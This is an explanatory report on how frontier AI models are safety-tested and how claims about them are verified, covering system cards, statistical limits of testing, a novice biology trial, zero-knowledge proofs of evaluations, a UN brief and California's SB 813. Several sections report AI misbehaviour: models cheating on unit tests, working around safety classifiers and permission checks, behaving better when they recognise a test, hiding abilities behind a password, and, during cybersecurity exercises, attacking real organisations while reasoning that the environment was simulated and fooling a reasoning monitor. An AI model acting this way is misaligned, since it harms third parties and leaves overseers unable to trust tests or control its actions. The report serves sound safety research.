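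Højmark and colleagues tested the method on two models that another group had trained to cheat on unit tests. On one of the coding-style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. In a further check, a model that they had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about the method.

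The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and these versions had no safety training, so they were not the o3 that OpenAI released. But the honesty result is a serious problem for anyone who tests models for safety. The late version that had learned the grader rewards honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, so it would have done well on a test of honesty.

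## Safety tests of frontier models before release

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer has to predict how it will behave with millions of users, mainly by testing it. The developer reports the results in a long document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, has about 210 pages.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, and its safeguards block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

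### What Anthropic tested and concluded

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do if it tries. Developers sometimes run these tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a question gives no sign of whether it knows the answer. An alignment test looks at what the model chooses to do, such as whether it lies about having finished a task. Anthropic's main conclusions about Mythos 5.1 were:

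| Area | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Automated tests and tests run by people | Could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one |
| Automated AI research | Internal measures and outside testing | Low risk, because the model is well below Anthropic's own researchers and engineers |
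| Cybersecurity | Several sets of tasks on finding and exploiting software flaws | The strongest abilities of any model Anthropic had released |
| Covert influence campaigns | A simulated campaign, using a helpful-only version | Inconclusive, because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people |
| Misaligned behaviour | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of use inside the company, and study of the model's internals | Low risk of catastrophic harm, where the previous rating was "very low" |

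OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Anthropic concluded that its model could help people build known biological weapons, and it relies on safeguards to keep that help from the public. It wrote that it held its judgment about new weapons "with some uncertainty".

The alignment tests gave mixed results. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which grades what a model does in simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to believe users who claimed authorisation it could not check. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with the checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the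 completions that Anthropic monitored.

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. METR (2026), an outside organization, assessed only whether the model could speed up AI research. It had access to the model for 10 business days, could read the model's reasoning, and ran a few tasks. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR is therefore more independent than Anthropic's own staff, but it would have had trouble noticing anything Anthropic left out.

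Later that month, METR (2026) wrote that a similar evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with the thresholds in Anthropic's policies. METR was right to separate this empirical evaluation from compliance verification. Readers of a system card also have to trust that the developer ran the tests as described, although cryptographic records or independent auditors could reduce the need for that trust.

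### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers see no failures in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^n.

The testers can reject any failure rate p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest rate they cannot reject is the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

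After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 clean trials are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million clean trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

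Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. If a model passed all of 2,000 trials drawn at random from ordinary use, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 0.15%. That bound doesn't apply to the audit, because people wrote its scenarios to expose problems rather than sampling them from ordinary use. The audit is therefore better at finding problems than 2,000 random conversations would be, but its results can't be converted directly into a failure rate for ordinary use.

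Random trials are particularly likely to miss rare behaviour. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around its safeguards in at most 0.01% of uses. At that rate, 2,000 random trials would have about an 18% chance of including at least one case. Anthropic found the cases it reported by monitoring real work.

A low failure rate is less reassuring when people misuse a model deliberately, because attackers can try thousands of times, learn from failed attempts and share methods that work.

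### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around 10^-8 per hour of operation and says that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. By the same rule of three, testers would need 300 million hours without a failure to support a claim that a system meets this rate. That is about 34,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for a thousand copies running at once.

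Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also argued that combining separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testers could then measure each program's failure rate in a reasonable time and multiply the three rates. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they don't, to the required precision, would take about as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. Developers who protect an AI model with several layers of safeguards face the same difficulty.

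Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. If the program then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To be 99% confident of the next 1,000 hours, the engineer would need 99,000 hours without failure. A careful development process or a good record with similar programs would justify a more optimistic starting assumption, but Littlewood and Strigini found such evidence too weak to establish failure rates as low as one in a billion hours.

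AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a large company can afford 3 million short conversations. Most chatbot failures also do much less damage than a failure of flight controls, so a rate of 0.1% is often tolerable. That rate is too high for the few failures that could contribute to mass casualties, which are the ones dangerous-capability tests cover.

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials in English without a failure, but 10% of real conversations are in other languages, where the model fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%, five times the supposed upper bound, and a model with a million conversations a day would fail in 5,000 of them. More trials in English would lower the calculated bound without changing the real rate.

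This assumption is especially doubtful for agents, which choose their own sources and tools and may remember earlier work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. For example, an agent with a memory may not be the same system a week after its test, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues argue that the weak point is the inference from the test to the system in use, which can fail even when the test data are accurate. They think narrower claims are still defensible, such as one limited to a specified set of missions, and that test results should have an expiry date.

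### A biology trial with 153 novices

A model may do very well on tests of biological knowledge, such as exam questions about viruses, and still be little help to someone who has never used a pipette. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) examined this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet only. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represent the kind of work involved in producing a virus from its genetic code. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

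The main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059).

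Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, with a probability of between 81% and 96% that this reflected a real advantage.

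The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of the people who had them still did not finish. It also shows that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps in practice. But it is weak evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that a standard 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the AI group. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting it.

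The result is even weaker evidence about later models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's November 2026 model a score of about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Scores on this test have risen steadily since 2023. Hong and colleagues found a gap between test scores and what novices could do in the laboratory, so the score doesn't show that a novice with GPT-6.2 Astra could now do the work. But the gap may no longer be as wide as it was in 2025. Only another trial could show whether novices can now do the work, and if it takes months, newer models will usually have been released by the time it reports.

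### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to search the web for obscure facts but identified the test and decrypted the test's answers. This matters for safety tests because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it does in use.

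Anthropic's behavioural audit has measured how often models treat a situation as a test and this affects a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that this happened. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card.

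That post criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. This effect matters more than the 43% figure, because a model that recognises every test could still be tested reliably if it behaved the same regardless, while one that recognises only a few could still mislead its testers.

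Suppose, for simplicity, that a model recognises 43% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 1,710 would be informative about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.18%. That correction is fairly small. But the model might be most likely to recognise the scenarios in which it might otherwise misbehave, because testers have to construct those deliberately. Testers might then learn almost nothing from even a very large number of clean trials.

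There is a little evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they believe they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and, in some runs, added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Claude Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. If tests in general had the same effect on Fable 5.2 as this line, they would understate its cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the difference between the two models is large enough to deserve a proper study.

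Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse, because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during safety tests. In August it found a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September.

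One outside partner had built all the exercises. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

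In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and concluded that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention real harm, but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue.

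Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a copy, and stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most reruns.

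Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time, but only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems. This limitation seems hard to avoid, because nobody can responsibly let a model attack real companies as a test.

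The incidents also illustrate Butler and Finelli's point about independent failures. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught them. It caught all but the Mythos 5 incident, where it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the monitor would therefore have greatly underestimated the chance that both would fail. Anthropic found that a different safeguard, the classifiers on its public models, would have blocked the three main attacks.

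According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company's alignment tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. These additions should make a repeat less likely. But Anthropic expects its tests to have other gaps, and it says that designing tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

### What tests can find and rule out

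Despite these problems, tests have an important advantage over proofs because they examine the actual model rather than a mathematical description of it. They also find real failures that developers can fix.

SecureBio found such a failure in October 2026. It had access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading the safety checks on synthetic DNA orders. An early version, tested without the separate classifiers that normally screen biology requests, refused only 2.1% of them, although earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November.

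Versions with the full safeguards had refused all the requests, so most users would never have seen the failure. The repair was still worth making because attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and developers turn them off for some trusted customers. The result also depended heavily on the version tested, since reports on the October and November versions would have contained opposite findings about the model's own refusals.

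Tests can also support the conclusion that a model lacks some ability, if the testers try hard enough to bring out its best performance. This process, called elicitation, may involve removing safeguards, supplying good tools and allowing many attempts. If a model still fails under these conditions, an ordinary user is unlikely to do better with it. Ruling out a reliable ability takes far fewer trials than ruling out rare failures. A model that could do a task half the time would have only about a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures are enough.

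In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model could not replace rare experts in work on new biological weapons, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had led the company to the same judgment about Mythos 5.1. This argument is reasonable if the weaknesses are real, but a model that deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, would produce the same results, as would testers who gave up too soon. Although Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, it also found the model unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

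The argument also fails once models pass the tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of information from Anthropic. In November, METR (2026) was again "uncertain" about Mythos 5.2 but thought full automation unlikely. It referred readers to its separate assessment, which used much more of Anthropic's internal information.

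## The United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, is about how governments could rely less on what a rival says about its most powerful AI. Few governments would take a rival's word for this. Readers of a system card have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they have to rely mostly on what the developer chose to report. The board consists of independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General, and its views are not official UN positions. David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, who both want proofs about AI systems, reviewed the brief. Specialists in compliance verification, including Mauricio Baker, Ben Harack and Aaron Scher, took part in the expert roundtable behind it. The UN published the brief on 13 June 2025 with a web summary, *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists computing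 power among the most promising routes to verification.

The board defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, it extends this to claims about how people develop and use AI systems, and gives five main examples. They need quite different evidence:

| What someone would verify | Evidence that could support it | What the evidence is about |
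|---|---|---|
| Size and speed of computing resources | Chip counts, site visits, power meters | The developer's equipment |
| Properties of a training run | Signed records, re-running samples of the training | What the developer did |
| Use of specified safety tests and safeguards | Test records, audits, interviews with staff | What the developer did |
| Uses of the finished system | Logs, signed records from the chips | What operators and users did |
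| Evaluation results on "capabilities and propensities" | Scores, plus reasons to think the test measures the right thing | The model |

The first four, unlike the last, are matters of compliance verification, and inspectors could check most of them without understanding the model. To see how the last differs, suppose a developer has agreed to ask its model 1,000 questions about weapons. An auditor can attest that the developer asked them, which is an action, and that the model gave 12 dangerous answers, which is a result. An auditor who attests that the model has no propensity to help attackers is vouching for what it would do in conversations that nobody has had yet.

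Read strictly, the brief's definition of verification covers only the results. But the board also suggests that verification could provide trusted information about "AI capacities and trajectories" and make AI's "capacities and tendencies" more transparent. These claims are about models and go beyond that definition.

The board warns, however, that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, and that current interpretability techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties. Its list of what people can verify now or soon no longer includes capabilities and propensities. It keeps the amount, use and location of computing power, the origin of training data, and compliance with protocols for safety tests and safeguards, all of which concern people's conduct.

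For monitoring equipment built into chips that would work between rival states, the board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A government can't plan much around a range that wide, but a single date in the middle would have hidden how much the experts disagree.

### The case for one broad definition

A defender of the board's definition could point out that "verify" needs an object. People use "measure" for both weighing flour and timing a race without confusion, because they say what they measured. Proof, inspection and testing can likewise share a word as long as the speaker always names the claim. The board mostly does this, since its definition for AI is about attesting to claims and it lists those claims.

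A broad definition of verification also has practical advantages. Harack and colleagues limit the term to compliance with an agreement between states, which excludes a company voluntarily proving a test score to its customers. But the same kind of signed record could support that company's claim today and a government's claim of treaty compliance later. An agreement might also need several kinds of evidence at once, for example if it required every model above a certain size to pass a test.

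The defence is sound, but it depends on people saying which claim is being verified, and they often don't. The title *Verification of Frontier AI* doesn't specify one. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the brief in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* and argues that verification will be essential to AI governance, just as it has been central to arms control and climate agreements. Arms inspectors checked particular claims, such as how many warheads a missile carried. A minister who reads that AI needs verification too could easily conclude that someone knows how to check whether a model is safe.

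### How an attested evaluation works

Evaluation results are the hardest item on the board's list to verify, partly because the evidence has to come from a model that its developer wants to keep secret. An attested evaluation supports only the claim that the model with fingerprint H, a hash of its parameters, scored s on test set T.

One way to produce such a record is confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that hides code and data even from the computer's owner. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program that both can read. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the evaluator supplies the encrypted questions. The chip decrypts them internally, computes the model's hash, runs the test, and releases only the score. It signs the result with a secret key stored in the chip.

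This is fast enough to use on a large scale, but everyone has to trust the chip. Anyone who extracted its key could sign a record of a test that never happened. The board thinks the confidentiality is unlikely to withstand everything a state could try, and Harack and colleagues warn that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to a chip might defeat any control built into it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) noted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, while a frontier model needs many.

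The alternative is a cryptographic proof, which doesn't require anyone to trust the developer's hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to do this for many kinds of model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer publishes H and keeps the parameters secret.
2. It runs the model on every question in T and records the questions and answers.
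3. For each answer, it produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a short file showing that some set of parameters with the hash H turns this question into this answer, without revealing the parameters.
4. Anyone can check the files, confirm that they all contain the same H, and count the correct answers to get s.

In this simple version, anyone who checks the files also sees the model's answers, which would be a problem for a test about biological weapons. The developer can avoid this by adding another proof that someone has checked all the files and that the total is s, then publishing only the total.

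To make a proof, the developer first turns the model's arithmetic into equations. South and colleagues needed about 9.4 million equations for a small language model with 250,000 parameters, the largest model they profiled apart from an image generator. In outline, the developer then combines the equations into polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1) and commits to them before learning where the checker will test them. If any step of the calculation is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Different polynomials of degree 10 million can agree at no more than 10 million points, so a checker who compares them at one random point out of more than 10^70 will almost certainly detect the error. Wang (2026) calculates in *NanoZK* that a false proof for a 32-layer model would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10^-37, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

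Equations of this kind handle addition and multiplication well, but language models also use functions such as exponentials. Wang replaced these functions with tables of 65,536 values and measured almost no effect on the models' predictions. Because of this replacement, the proof is, strictly speaking, about a slightly rounded copy of the model.

The proof covers only the answers the model has already given to the questions in T, so it isn't formal verification of the model's behaviour.

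### What the proofs cost

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. The general-purpose method that South and colleagues used was especially slow for language models, which need a separate proof for each token they generate. Newer systems exploit the structure of these models. Wang's system proves each layer separately, so many processors can work at once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proofs about training, which also has to prove the operations a model uses to answer a question.

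| System | Parameters in the model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds |
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token |
| zkLLM, as described by Anchuri and colleagues | Up to 13 billion | About 15 minutes |
| Wang | 124 million | About 14 minutes, or 2 minutes on 12 processors (both projected) |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes for 512 tokens |

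These figures come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. The last one also excludes the time needed to commit to the model's parameters, about two minutes per billion. Checking a proof is much faster than making one. The proof that took 46 minutes to make took 2.7 seconds to check.

A frontier model may have a trillion parameters or more. The largest model in *zkLLMPoT* had 104 times as many parameters as the smallest, but proving took only 8.3 times as long. If that pattern continued, a proof covering 512 tokens from a trillion-parameter model would take about 16 minutes. If proving time instead grew in proportion to model size, the proof would take nearly three hours. A test with 1,000 questions of that length would take 11 to 116 days on the same hardware, or at most a little over a day if split across 100 such machines.

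This crude extrapolation suggests that proving one short written test may soon be practical for a large AI company. Proving every reply to the public would take at least 11,000 machines working around the clock, assuming a million replies of 512 tokens a day. Tests of agents are also difficult, because a single task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the part of the proof that needs the most computation grows roughly with the square of the length.

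Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by accepting a weaker guarantee. The company commits to the output of every neuron. The checker picks a random neuron in the last layer and confirms that its value follows from the true weights and the neurons feeding into it. The checker then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. If the company had used a very different model, the values would not fit the true weights. In the experiments, the check caught every such substitution. It's less clear whether it would catch a small change, such as extra training that removes a model's refusals.

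### What the record leaves open

Even if the cryptography works perfectly and a developer proves that its model gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 questions, every weakness of safety tests still applies. South and colleagues concede that such a record is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Harack and colleagues describe a model that hides its dangerous abilities until someone enters a password. That model would pass the test, and the record of its score would be accurate. They conclude that tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do.

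Scher and Thiergart consider confirming that the evaluator has the right model, and keeping both sides' secrets, to be narrow engineering problems that researchers have nearly solved in theory for basic tests. They consider making tests effective to be a long-term scientific problem. In 2024 they guessed that it would take one to five years to find a way to prove that testers had brought out a model's full abilities, and added that this might be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

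The record may also omit failed attempts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. If a model gave at least one dangerous answer in 90% of runs, a developer who ran the test 22 times would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one clean run, and could publish a valid proof of that run alone. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the random choices in advance, but only if they anticipate the problem.

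The model with fingerprint H may not be the one that people are using. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, as Scher and Thiergart point out, and any change to the parameters gives a new fingerprint. A dishonest company could also show auditors a well-behaved model and serve a different one to the public. South and colleagues propose letting users and auditors challenge the company to prove that a particular reply came from the model with fingerprint H. The company can answer the user immediately and produce the proof later, so challenges need not slow the service. If the company used another model for 1% of replies, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of detecting it.

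A matching H identifies only the parameters. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, would presumably have the same fingerprint. A score the developer obtained with the safeguards on could be seriously misleading about a copy without them. The record would be more informative if the fingerprint also covered the model's safeguards, standing instructions and tools.

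Finally, the evaluator may want to keep T secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. The developer then has to run a test it cannot read. Harack and colleagues give the example of a government that secretly tests whether a rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the rival's forces. A neutral country could inspect the test first, but both sides would have to trust that country.

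### Verification of AI and verification by AI

The phrase "AI verification" can also mean either verifying AI or using AI to verify something else. The board's brief was about checking claims about AI. On 23 September 2025, three months after it came out, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international push to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust". He was proposing to use AI to check whether countries were secretly developing weapons.

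The two are especially easy to confuse here because others have suggested agreements to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons, and such agreements would require verifying AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in *Trump-Xi Summit* that Trump and Xi Jinping's September 2026 meeting was an opportunity to start filling a "leadership vacuum" on AI advances, especially where they concern bioweapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, was sceptical of calls for an international agreement on the subject.

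The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and covers nearly every country, but it has no system for verifying compliance. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 after years of negotiation. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible. The same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer may not be able to tell a legitimate project from a covert one.

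AI doesn't remove this difficulty, though it could help in other ways, such as by scanning public information for signs of secret programmes. Suppose an AI system examined 10,000 laboratories, five of which were working on weapons, and flagged 99% of the guilty ones and 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 105, of which about 100 would be innocent. That list would greatly help inspectors decide where to go, but the convention has no inspectors. Fluegel writes that the experts disagree about how useful AI would be, but that none expects it to fill the gap alone.

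Other governments would also need a reason to trust the system. They might worry that an American model would overlook some laboratories and flag others, so the model itself would have to be verified first. An attested evaluation could show them that the system in use was the one they had examined. They would still have to agree on how to test its accuracy, and few secret weapons programmes have been discovered that could serve as test cases. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar system for AI agreements, an "evaluations bot" that rival governments would build together to examine each other's models. They acknowledge that this works only if the bot is competent, trustworthy and hard to attack. Governments would need some way to establish that it is.

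Little has come of Trump's proposal so far. Russia called it "brilliant", but the White House published no plan. The fullest account of what happened next is The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, whose author has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years. On 15 December 2025, US officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva to explain the idea. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, listed uses for AI such as helping countries fill in their voluntary reports, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He suggested that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he didn't mention AI when he discussed verification itself in his final paragraph. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped audience questions about how anyone would ensure that an AI verification system worked.

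The convention's working group had failed to finish its report the week before and had scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026. Its draft included a proposal to set up another group to develop concrete verification measures. When the working group met again on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* in The Brussels Times.

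## California's independent verification organizations

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which will let California designate some AI auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An IVO is an auditor that has convinced the state of its expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official text.

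The definition does not mention verifying anything. Apart from the organisations' name, a form of the word "verify" appears only once in the body of the law, which requires applicants to supply documents so that the state can "verify the accuracy" of their applications.

### What the law provides

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for example after false statements in an audit report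 or a lapse in cybersecurity.

The law sets no level of acceptable risk and no test that a model must pass. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether to designate each applicant. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help the agency identify standards.

The law states that no one who develops, deploys or operates an AI system has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It also gives IVOs no right to see a company's models or records. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on its methods, funding, governance and any changes to its application. It does not have to report its findings about any AI system.

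Suppose an AI system gives a patient dangerous advice and the patient sues the developer. If an auditor had examined the system under a standard identified through this law, the audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could use it as evidence of care, but the patient could still win, perhaps by showing that the audit did not cover medical advice. Failure to follow one of the standards would not by itself make the developer liable.

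If a company advertises that a California-designated independent verification organization (IVO) has examined its model, a buyer can infer from the law only that the state considered the organization competent. The buyer would reasonably also assume that someone had confirmed that the model was safe, or at least that a particular claim about it was true, but the law guarantees neither. To learn what claim the IVO checked, against what standard and on what evidence, the buyer would need the IVO's findings, which the law does not require anyone to publish.

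Some of the news coverage was misleading too. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is wrong about SB 813. CIO Dive reported that the law establishes how the organisations can assess AI "for compliance with state law", but the law says that an IVO need not assess this. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, is more careful. It calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" that will help ensure that AI remains safe. The scheme might do so if developers hire IVOs and act on what they find.

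Singapore's AI Verify has a similar name but a clearer warning. A government agency launched this testing framework and software toolkit in 2022, and it combines technical tests with checks on a developer's processes. Its makers say it does not guarantee that a system tested with it is completely safe or free from risks or biases. California's agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but a buyer who sees only the phrase "independent verification organization" in an advertisement may never read that statement.

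### How the bill lost its verifying clause

The name suited earlier versions of the bill better. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill began as a plan for the Attorney General to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

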